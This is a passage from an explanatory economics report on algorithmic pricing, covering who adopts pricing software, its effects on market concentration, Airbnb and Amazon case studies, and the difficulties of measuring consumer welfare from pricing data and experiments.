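Hepner told the Senate hearing about a similar allegation against Target. In 2022, seven Californian district attorneys claimed in a lawsuit that Target's app raised prices, sometimes by $100, once a shopper entered the area around a store. Someone already at the store is less likely to go elsewhere. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegation.

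Li also cites a report that the office supplies retailer Staples often showed lower prices online to people with a competing shop within about 20 miles. Both cases suggest that people with fewer convenient alternatives can pay more, though neither involves income directly. Whether those people are also poorer depends on the product and the place.

The FTC has raised the same concern about ride-hailing. In August 2026 it proposed a policy under which it could be illegal not to disclose that a price was set using personal data. According to TechSpot, one of the FTC's examples is a company that raises a fare because it knows the customer has no competing app. The example illustrates how the policy would apply and isn't evidence that any company does this.

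The Instacart test found no link between income and prices, but this is little help in deciding between the two arguments, because random prices wouldn't depend on income anyway. Researchers could learn more by recruiting people with different incomes and different access to rival shops, then comparing their prices at a seller known to personalise prices. New York's disclosure law can help researchers find such sellers, although Groundwork Collaborative points out that sellers don't have to disclose which data they used or whether the price went up or down.

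## Who uses pricing software and whether markets become more concentrated

Few businesses disclose how they set prices, so surveys and job adverts give only a rough idea of how common pricing software is.

### How common pricing software is

Between November 2025 and January 2026, the Bank of England asked more than 1,600 British firms about their pricing. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) reports that 21 per cent used algorithms to adjust prices to demand, capacity or competitors' prices. Firms' plans imply a rise to 31 per cent within a year. Personalised pricing was widespread in every sector, but the survey counted simple forms such as loyalty cards, and these made up most of what it found. Lombardelli and Patel think that fear of a customer backlash may hold British firms back more than the limits of the technology do.

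Pricing software has spread widely among British hotels. About 15 per cent of room rates changed from one month to the next in 2005, compared with roughly 80 per cent today. Hotel prices rose about as much as the prices of other services over those 20 years, but that comparison doesn't show what rooms would have cost without the software.

A survey of 71 pricing managers by Spann and colleagues gives a much higher figure, with about 68 per cent working for a company that used pricing algorithms for at least some products. But the researchers recruited mainly through an organisation for pricing professionals, and more than two thirds of the companies had over 1,000 staff. About half of the companies with algorithms changed prices once a quarter or less often, and only 57 per cent used competitors' prices as an input. Managers therefore use the term "algorithmic pricing" for more than software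 that responds to a rival's price within minutes.

Managers who avoided pricing algorithms tended to overestimate the benefits, but they worried about losing control, using software they couldn't explain and seeming unfair to customers. Spann and colleagues also interviewed five pricing executives, who were more worried about price wars than about collusion.

The same researchers write that a third of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon probably used pricing algorithms. This appears to be a mistake, because the figure seems to come from dividing the 543 sellers that Chen, Mislove and Wilson identified by the 1,641 products they tracked.

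### Large firms hire first

*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses American job adverts to measure how adoption of AI pricing has changed. It counts an advert as an AI pricing job if it asks for a skill such as machine learning and contains the word "pricing". These jobs made up 0.12 per cent of all pricing adverts in 2010, 1.61 per cent in 2021 and 1.34 per cent in early 2024. From 2016 to 2024, the share was highest in transport, at more than 2.5 per cent, followed by the information sector at 2.2 per cent.

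The job adverts show which firms want specialists, but not how many firms use pricing software, because a shop that rents the software doesn't need to hire anyone. According to the Kansas City Fed, part of the American central bank, the consultancy Deloitte posted the most AI pricing jobs, and some of that work was probably on clients' prices. JPMorgan Chase came seventh, but "pricing" at a bank may refer to loans or securities.

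Larger companies were more likely to advertise AI pricing jobs. Adams and colleagues' estimates imply that a publicly traded company with twice the sales of another in 2010 was about 7 percentage points more likely to have posted such an advert by early 2024, after accounting for differences in productivity, research spending and several other traits.

Companies that moved further towards AI pricing also grew faster. When the AI share of a company's pricing jobs rose by one percentage point, its sales grew by about 1.1 per cent more between 2010 and 2023. The link was strongest for the largest third of companies and too weak to distinguish from zero for the smallest third. Markups, however, rose clearly only in the middle third.

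These links don't prove that AI pricing caused the growth, because a company that was expanding for other reasons may also have hired more AI staff. Even the smallest third of the companies are publicly traded, so the results provide little evidence about small marketplace sellers.

### More sales, more data

Pricing algorithms may need "vast amounts of granular data", as the OECD (2025) points out. A seller with more customers collects such data faster. If the extra data leads to better prices that attract more customers, the seller's advantage could grow.

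Suppose a lamp costs a website $10 to supply. At $30, 5 per cent of visitors buy it, and at $33, 4 per cent do. The average profit per visitor is $1 at the lower price and 92 cents at the higher one. The seller doesn't know this in advance, so it tests both prices and keeps the one that earned more.

| Visitors shown each price | Chance of keeping the worse price | Average loss of profit |
|---|---|---|
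| 1,000 | 34% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

In this example, a seller with 100 times as much data earns less than 3 per cent more, and most of that gain comes from the first 10,000 visitors. The advantage is greater if the seller sets separate prices for many consumer segments, because each segment needs enough visitors of its own.

Even a fairly small amount of data can be useful. ZipRecruiter needed data on fewer than 8,000 employers to find prices that raised its revenue by 84 per cent. The idea that a data advantage keeps growing is still only a theory. Adams and colleagues' own model contains a single firm that pays to learn about its customers. The model can explain why a large firm gains more from pricing technology, but it cannot show whether that firm takes customers from smaller ones.

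### Fixed costs

Developing pricing software costs roughly the same however much a firm sells. If a pricing team costs $500,000 a year and raises profit by 1 per cent of sales, it pays for itself only if the firm's annual sales exceed $50 million. In Adams and colleagues' model, which includes such a fixed cost, more firms adopt AI pricing as computing gets cheaper, starting with the largest.

The order in which companies adopted AI pricing fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't measure the fixed cost. Large firms are also more likely to use other kinds of business software. In 2025, 69 per cent of large firms in the European Union used software that analyses data to support decisions, compared with 11 per cent of small ones, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*.

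Physical shops also have to install equipment. The gift-shop chain in Spann and colleagues' case study started with electronic price labels in about 20 per cent of a typical shop's product categories and had reached only 60 per cent by the seventh year.

A software supplier can spread the cost of development over many clients, which reduces the advantage of large sellers. But the market for pricing software may also become concentrated, as happened with rent-setting software when RealPage bought its main rival.

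### When rivals follow

A dominant firm can also gain if its rivals' software follows its price increases, because responding to rivals' prices can soften competition, as Brown and MacKay argue in *Data and Price Competition* (2025). So far, this gain has appeared only in the simulations by Brown and MacKay and by Kim described earlier.

A dominant firm can earn more profit without the market becoming more concentrated. If Amazon and a rival both raise the price of a kettle from $30 to $33, customers have little new reason to switch between them, and the higher price may attract new sellers. Concentration would rise if the dominant firm used its profits to buy competitors or outlast them in a price war. Brown and MacKay's simulations suggest that a merger with a competitor would raise prices by more than competition authorities usually expect.

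### Cheap tools for small sellers

A small marketplace seller can rent a cheap repricer instead of developing its own software, and it doesn't need much data because its rivals' prices are public. Apparent repricer users on Amazon won the Buy Box more often, but this doesn't show that the software was the reason or that it helped small sellers stay in business.

Better evidence on small sellers comes from Airbnb, whose Smart Pricing tool sets nightly prices for hosts. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (Zhang, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) covers just over 9,000 properties in seven large American cities. Hosts adopted the tool for only 22.5 per cent of them. Adopters' average price fell by 5.7 per cent, but their daily revenue rose by 8.6 per cent, which implies about 15 per cent more nights booked. Hosts chose whether to adopt, so the gain might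 have been smaller for those who didn't.

Higher revenue doesn't always mean higher profit. A host who charges $100 and lets a flat for 15 nights a month earns $1,500. With the average changes in price and occupancy, the host would charge about $94, let it for about 17 nights and earn $1,629. If each extra night costs more than about $57 in cleaning and the host's time, the host's profit falls. Airbnb still gains, because it takes a share of revenue rather than profit.

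In *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, Huang (2021) uses a structural model to study pricing on Airbnb, where hosts who set their own prices find it burdensome to keep adjusting them. Huang estimates that this and similar difficulties reduce guests' welfare by 14 per cent and hosts' profits by up to 15 per cent. Airbnb's pricing algorithm doesn't fully solve the problem because it ignores the value of hosts' time. In the model, nearly all of the difficulties disappear if Airbnb decides how prices vary from night to night and each host sets the overall price level.

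### Black and white hosts on Airbnb

Before Airbnb introduced its pricing tool, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar properties in similar places. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues used software to infer hosts' race from their profile photos. Black hosts who adopted the tool gained $13.92 a day and white hosts who adopted it gained $5.22, according to the Rotman School of Management, where one of the researchers works. This closed 71 per cent of the earnings gap among adopters.

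The tool recommended similar prices for equivalent properties, whatever the host's race. But the Rotman School of Management explains that demand for Black hosts' properties responds more strongly to price, so lower prices brought them more extra bookings. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues argue that a tool ignoring this difference doesn't find the most profitable price for either group, and that Black hosts lose more as a result.

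Black hosts were 41 per cent less likely to adopt the tool, and the revenue gap between all white and Black hosts grew after its introduction. Lower adoption alone doesn't explain this. If 20 per cent of white hosts and about 12 per cent of Black hosts adopted it, the average gain, counting hosts who didn't adopt it, would be about $1.04 for white hosts and $1.64 for Black hosts, which would narrow the gap slightly. The gap probably also grew because of changes among hosts without the tool. For example, Black hosts may have lost more bookings to adopters who cut their prices.

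Airbnb told Tech Brew (2021) that the number of active American listings using the tool had grown by more than 50 per cent in three years, but didn't say how many of the new users were Black.

### Apple, Amazon and the Buy Box

Pricing software doesn't help sellers that a marketplace excludes. In October 2018, Apple agreed to supply Amazon directly, and the two companies limited the number of other sellers of Apple products on Amazon to about 20 in each country. Amazon removed the rest on 4 January 2019. Apple said the agreement would reduce counterfeits.

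In a preliminary draft, *Demand Steering and Market Selection*, Li and Shakhgildyan (2026) compare what happened to iPads in six countries covered by the agreement with what happened in Canada and Mexico, which weren't covered. They also use Samsung tablets to check for changes that affected all tablets.

| Country | iPad sellers, before and after | Average Buy Box price | Amazon's share of the Buy Box |
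|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 868 → 80 | €467 → €475 | 0% → 21% |
| Germany | 350 → 21 | €700 → €758 | 1% → 40% |
| France | 165 → 11 | €725 → €850 | 3% → 55% |
| Italy | 194 → 14 | €624 → €854 | 1% → 56% |
| Spain | 185 → 8 | €684 → €845 | 6% → 59% |
| Japan | 448 → 14 | €512 → €951 | 0% → 86% |
| Canada (not covered) | 55 → 56 | €563 → €517 | 1% → 3% |
| Mexico (not covered) | 24 → 20 | €663 → €737 | 3% → 1% |

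Li and Shakhgildyan estimate that the agreement reduced the number of sellers by about 90 per cent and the number of iPad listings by 55 per cent, and raised the average Buy Box price by about 16 per cent. The mix of models also changed, so the same iPad did not necessarily cost 16 per cent more. Many older models disappeared, and new ones were introduced at an average price of about €1,140, compared with €620 for those already on sale.

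Li and Shakhgildyan therefore also follow iPads that were on sale both before and after the agreement. Prices fell gradually for models that Amazon didn't start selling itself, as is usual for ageing electronics. When Amazon did start selling a model, it won the Buy Box about 70 per cent of the time and prices held steady at around €700. They conclude that Amazon's control of the Buy Box kept prices high, and that the loss of sellers didn't raise prices by itself.

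The country figures fit this conclusion, since prices rose least in the United States, where Amazon took the smallest share of the Buy Box. But the United States also lost only 13 per cent of its listings, compared with 74 per cent in Japan, so the changing mix of models could explain much of the pattern.

The comparison between models has a similar weakness. The models Amazon chose to sell were newer and more popular, and they went from about 17 sellers each to two, while the others went from about five to three. Prices therefore held up where far more competitors had left, so the loss of sellers may have mattered more than Li and Shakhgildyan suggest.

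It is also unclear why Amazon won the Buy Box so often. Li and Shakhgildyan think the algorithm favoured Amazon, because other sellers who used Amazon's warehouses did less well. But an American lawsuit alleges that Apple gave Amazon discounts of up to 10 per cent, which could have let Amazon win by charging less. Comparing offers for the same iPad at the same moment would help separate these explanations.

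The agreement between Apple and Amazon made the market more concentrated. The sellers it removed had held 55 to 60 per cent of the Buy Box in the six countries. They were smaller than the sellers who stayed, but their customer ratings were no worse, which counts against the argument that the agreement removed bad sellers. Spain's competition authority fined Apple and Amazon a total of €194 million in 2023, but a court suspended the fines during the appeal.

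This concentration resulted from a contract and the Buy Box algorithm rather than pricing software. The contract restricted who could sell iPads, and the algorithm selected the offer most shoppers saw. The data don't show which sellers used repricers, but no repricer could have reinstated a seller who had been removed.

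## Why the welfare effects are hard to measure

Researchers studying algorithmic pricing have to work around several gaps in their data, including missing information about who uses repricers. The most basic gap is that sales records don't show the maximum each person would have paid, which is needed to calculate consumer surplus.

### Demand at prices nobody has charged

Consumer surplus is the area between the demand curve and the price, so calculating it requires knowing how many people would buy at every higher price. Suppose a shop sells 100 umbrellas at $10, and a small price test shows that it loses five sales for each extra dollar. If demand is a straight line, sales reach zero at $30 and consumer surplus is

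100² ÷ (2 × 5) = $1,000

If demand is exponential, each extra dollar drives away about 5 per cent of the remaining buyers, so some people would still pay far more than $30. Consumer surplus is then

100² ÷ 5 = $2,000

Both curves fit the test results equally well. A third common curve, on which a 1 per cent price rise always cuts sales by half a per cent, implies infinite consumer surplus.

A change in surplus is easier to estimate, because it depends only on demand between the old and new prices. Suppose the price rises from $10 to $25 and sales fall from 100 to 40. Buyers lose at least $600, because 40 of them pay $15 more. They lose at most $1,500, which would be the loss if all 60 people who stopped buying had been willing to pay almost $25.

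Kang and Vasserman (2022), in *Robust Bounds for Welfare Analysis*, show how mild assumptions narrow such a range. If each extra dollar on the price deters no more buyers than the one before, a straight demand line gives the largest possible loss, $1,050. If buyers also become more sensitive to percentage price changes as the price rises, a curve that holds this sensitivity constant gives the smallest, about $916. A researcher who draws a straight line for convenience may therefore report an extreme estimate rather than a typical one. According to Kang and Vasserman, Cohen and colleagues estimated demand for UberX at several fares but joined the points with straight lines.

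Researchers can also calculate how wrong their demand curve would have to be to reverse their conclusion, using a method from Kang and Vasserman's *Robustness Measures for Welfare Analysis* (2025). *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (2026) reports a range of welfare effects because its calculations extend to quantities at which nobody has estimated demand.

A seller's choices provide further information. Suppose a seller with no costs charges everyone $10 and sells 100 units. It then splits the same customers into two groups and sells 80 units at $8 to one group and 40 units at $12 to the other.

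At most 45 people in the second group were buying at $10. If 46 had been, charging everyone $8 would have sold at least 126 units and earned at least $1,008, so the seller wouldn't have chosen $10. At least 55 people in the first group were therefore already buying, and together they now save at least $110. The second group loses at most $90, so consumers as a whole gain at least $20, whatever the shape of demand. The formula in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* raises this minimum to about $23. But the method assumes that demand didn't change and that the seller always chose its most profitable prices.

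### Guessing who uses the software

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, say a key reason nobody had linked the adoption of pricing software to higher prices was that researchers lacked information about firms' software. Researchers usually infer adoption from how prices move, and errors in that inference affect their results.

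Suppose 80 per cent of the firms that researchers flag as users really use pricing software, as do 10 per cent of the firms they don't flag. If the software has the same effect on every user, a simple comparison gives

measured effect = true effect × (0.8 − 0.1)

If the software raises a user's price by 10 per cent, the average price rises by 8 per cent among flagged firms and by 1 per cent among the others. Comparing the two groups therefore gives an estimate of 7 percentage points, or 70 per cent of the true effect.

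*Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (Denteh and Kédagni, 2022) shows that the error can be worse when the effect varies between firms. If prices rise by 1 per cent at the users that researchers flag and by 10 per cent at those they miss, the measured effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.2 per cent. The software appears to lower prices although it raises them at every firm that uses it. This could happen if researchers flag firms that change prices often, but the software that raises prices most keeps them high and stable.

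Denteh and Kédagni recommend publishing a range of estimates based on plausible error rates. In the first example, researchers might believe that 70 to 90 per cent of flagged firms use the software and that 5 to 15 per cent of the others do. A measured effect of 7 per cent would then imply a true effect of 8 to 13 per cent. A second source with different errors, such as a supplier's client list, can narrow the range.

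### When the comparison group reacts

Firms that buy pricing software differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups would be unfair even with a perfect list of users. The petrol and rent studies reduced this problem by using the decisions of petrol brands and the spread of software in other cities. But rivals also react to the software, so prices at firms without it aren't a reliable measure of what prices would have been if nobody had adopted it.

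In the earlier example of two firms that each charged $4, one firm installed software that always set its price 9 per cent below its rival's. The firm's price rose to $5 and the rival's to $5.50. A researcher who used the rival as the comparison group would conclude that the software had lowered prices by 50 cents.

Economists call this interference, and it also affects randomised experiments. Suppose a holiday website sells 1,000 nights at $100 each. It tests a price of $110 on a random half of its listings, which are otherwise alike.

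| | Nights sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All listings at $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| All listings at $110 | 950 | $104,500 |
| Test, half at $110 | 400 | $44,000 |
| Test, half at $100 | 575 | $57,500 |

In the test, the listings at $110 lose 100 of their usual 500 nights. Guests who give up on travelling account for 25 of these, and the other 75 nights go to the cheaper listings. The test suggests that the higher price cuts revenue by 23 per cent, but charging it everywhere would raise revenue by 4.5 per cent.

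In *Price Experimentation and Interference*, Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) prove that a price test can point in the wrong direction like this. When they applied their model to published estimates for Airbnb in large American cities, every market was at risk of this error. They also found a correction for small price changes in tests where half the listings get each price. In the example, the cheaper listings gained 75 nights, so the more expensive ones would regain about 75 if all prices rose. Adding these to the 400 gives 475 nights for half the website, or 950 for all of it.

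Experimenters can also reduce interference by randomising groups of competing listings instead of individual ones. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, tested this with a fee increase on Airbnb. In a quarter of the groups, they applied the higher fee to individual listings at random, and in the rest they applied the same fee to every listing in a group.

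Randomising individual listings gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing. Randomising whole groups of listings lowered the estimate by about 20 per cent, to roughly 0.28. The true bias in the individual design may be larger than this difference, because guests can still switch between groups. The group design is also less precise. If an experimenter sorts 10,000 listings into 500 groups, there are only 500 units to randomise, so chance differences between them matter much more.

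Another option is a switchback experiment, in which the whole market switches at random between two pricing rules. A ride-hailing app, for example, might use surge pricing throughout a city for one hour and a uniform fare for the next. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) reports that platforms worried about interference generally either use switchbacks or randomize by group.

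But the first rule still affects the market after the switch. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that drivers' locations and the trips in progress may still reflect the earlier fares. If drivers need 15 minutes to spread out again, researchers have to discard a quarter of each one-hour period. Longer periods waste less data, but they leave fewer switches, so a storm or a concert can distort the comparison more. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) calls this trade-off central to the design. Switchbacks suit Airbnb less well, because guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book.

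A better experiment for software that reacts to rivals would randomise whole markets. A supplier could offer its program to every petrol station in some towns and to none in others, so the comparison would include the stations' reactions to each other. The experiment would have to run for a long time, because margins at German stations began to rise only about a year after adoption.

### High prices with several explanations

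A high price can reflect weak competition or high costs. von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Robust Welfare under Imperfect Competition*, use a formula from 1982 that shows why price data alone can't separate them:

(price − cost) ÷ price = conduct ÷ elasticity

Cost here means the cost of one more unit. Elasticity is the percentage by which the market's sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Conduct measures market power, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 when firms maximise their joint profit.

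| Cost | Elasticity | Implied conduct | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2 | 1 | Joint profit maximisation |
| $75 | 2 | 0.5 | Two equal firms that compete through how much they sell |
| $75 | 4 | 1 | Joint profit maximisation |
| $100 | 2 | 0 | Perfect competition |

A $100 price is consistent with anything from perfect competition to full collusion, depending on the seller's costs and the elasticity of demand. A mistake about elasticity matters as much as a mistake about cost. The conduct test for apartment rents was open to both mistakes, because it had to estimate demand and infer landlords' costs.

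Better forecasts can also raise prices when they show that a later sale is more likely than the seller thought. Suppose a hotel room costs $20 to clean and might sell for $150 this evening. If the hotel sells it this morning, it pays for the cleaning and gives up the chance of a $130 profit this evening. If the hotel thinks that chance is 50 per cent, the full cost of selling this morning is $85 ($20 plus half of $130). If its software correctly raises the estimate to 80 per cent, the full cost rises to $124. The hotel may then charge more this morning even if competition hasn't changed.

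Companies have data that would help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Useful data | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden costs | Dated supplier invoices | Prices fall when costs fall, and rise when they rise |
| Better forecasts | Forecasts, bookings and unsold stock | Sellers without rivals benefit too, and forecasts become more accurate |
| Softer competition | The rivals' prices that the software reads, and its responses | Prices fall if the software can no longer react to rivals |

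The most informative experiment would keep the forecasting software but remove its data on rivals in randomly chosen markets. RealPage's settlement makes a similar change, though not at random.

Price and sales data alone can sometimes rule out an explanation. Suppose a seller with no costs goes from selling 100 units at $10 to selling 60 at $8 and 40 at $12, so its revenue falls from $1,000 to $960. Profitable price discrimination can't explain this, because the seller could have earned more by keeping the old price. By the logic of *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, demand or costs must have changed, or the seller was still experimenting.

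When researchers cannot determine the exact welfare effect, they can report a range. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer use prices and sales from before and after a tax change. They assume upper and lower limits for firms' conduct and for how much of the tax they pass on to buyers, along with a general restriction on the shape of demand, then calculate the smallest and largest possible effects on consumers and firms.

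### Compared with which price?

Suppose software charges an average of $11 for a product that used to cost $12. The seller's best uniform price is $10 and the competitive benchmark is $8. The software's price is 8 per cent below the old price, 10 per cent above the best uniform price and 38 per cent above the competitive benchmark.

The old price is the only one of the three on record, but costs and demand may have changed since the seller charged it. Researchers have to calculate the other two, so any error in their estimates of demand or costs also affects the baseline.

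The estimated effect of algorithmic pricing on consumers can depend heavily on the price used for comparison. At ZipRecruiter, uncapped personalised pricing lowered estimated consumer surplus by 25 per cent compared with the most profitable uniform price, and by 47 per cent compared with the company's original uniform price.

Even in a simulation, where the benchmark is exact, the same result can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. In one market in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, a set of changes to the information given to pricing agents raised consumer surplus from 33.7 to 66.1. This was an increase of 96 per cent, but surplus was still 8 per cent below the competitive benchmark of 71.5.

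### Whose gains count, and what listed prices leave out

Adding up the gains and losses from a new pricing system across consumer segments requires a judgement about how much each segment counts, even when the segments are the same size.

| Group | Change per person | Equal weights | Weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | +$3 | +3 | +6 |
| Middle income | +$1 | +1 | +1 |
| High income | −$6 | −6 | −3 |
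| Total | | −2 | +4 |

If a dollar counts the same for every group, consumers lose overall, but they gain if it counts double for the poorest group and half for the richest. Researchers can't determine the right weights from data, but they can report each group's result and the weight at which the conclusion changes. If the other two groups have a weight of 1, the total becomes positive once the poorest group's weight exceeds about 1.67.

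Measuring total welfare also requires choosing a weight for profit. Suppose that for every three customers, one from each group, the seller earns $3 more and consumers lose $2 in total. Total welfare rises by $1 if profit counts as much as consumer surplus, but falls if a dollar of profit counts for less than about 67 cents of consumer surplus. Farboodi and colleagues show that whether price discrimination raises welfare can depend on this weight.

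The changes themselves may be wrong if researchers use listed prices. What a ride really costs someone is closer to

listed fare − discounts + fees + waiting time × value of time

Suppose one car costs $12 and arrives in four minutes, while another costs $10 and arrives in 14. According to *Ride-Hailing and Urban Transportation*, taxi riders in Prague valued their time at an average of $13.21 an hour. At that rate, the ten minutes saved are worth $2.20, so the more expensive car is the better deal. A rider who values an hour at $6 would lose only $1 by waiting and would be better off with the cheaper car. Such differences are common. The quarter of Prague riders who valued their time most valued it about 3.5 times as highly as the quarter who valued it least.

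Estimates of the average value of riders' time also vary. The estimate from two experiments at Lyft, covering 14.8 million ride requests, was $19.38 an hour. Castillo's estimate for time spent waiting in Houston was $147 an hour, more than seven times as high. The cities and methods differ, but a gap this large could change estimates of how much surge pricing is worth to riders, because surge pricing affects both fares and waiting times.

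Quality is harder to quantify. Tracking the same model over time, as the iPad study did, avoids mistaking a switch to better models for a price rise, but it leaves out the value of new products and the loss of old ones.

### Who holds the data

Companies hold most of the information that would help with these problems, including their costs, discounts, forecasts and pricing software. This partly explains which markets researchers have studied. Uber, ZipRecruiter and Airbnb gave researchers access to their data. German law makes petrol prices public, and anyone can read prices on Amazon. Sellers that personalise prices and share no data are much harder to study.

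When companies choose whether to share their data with researchers, the resulting studies can be misleading as a group even if each one is accurate. Suppose pricing software benefits buyers at 50 companies and harms them at another 50. If 20 companies in the first group share their data but only 5 in the second do, 20 of the 25 resulting studies will show that buyers gain.

Researchers also depend on companies for jobs and money. The UberX study had five authors, two of whom were economists at Uber, according to UChicago News. Two of the five authors on the Airbnb fee experiment worked at Airbnb. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, reports that funding tends to influence which questions academics choose and how they interpret their findings. Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* warns that some journals accept certain kinds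 of company data only with the company's permission, which it says pushes research towards work that platforms approve of.

In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked economists and members of the American public how conflicts of interest affect their trust in a study. Trust fell by 20 per cent when the data were proprietary and by 52 per cent when a company could review the results. It rose by 12 per cent when the company had given up that right. Barrios and colleagues classed 39 per cent of papers in the American Economic Review from 2019 to 2023 as potentially conflicted, often because they relied on data that a company or other body could withhold.

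Those figures measure trust and potential conflicts, not errors. Barrios and colleagues also reviewed medical research, where industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that favoured the sponsor, though the gap was much smaller for randomised trials. Studies that use company data can still produce unflattering results. The ZipRecruiter study predicted a large loss for customers, and Castillo found that surge pricing made Uber drivers slightly worse off.

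Disclosure laws make researchers less dependent on companies' permission, but the published data may lack detail. Chicago makes ride-hailing companies report their trips, and its public records give fares to the nearest $2.50 and times to the nearest 15 minutes. Rounding can change a fare by up to $1.25, or 8 per cent of the median American Uber or Lyft fare in 2024. Most of these errors should cancel out over millions of trips, so researchers can use the records to compare average fares, but not to tell whether two people paid different prices for the same ride at the same moment.
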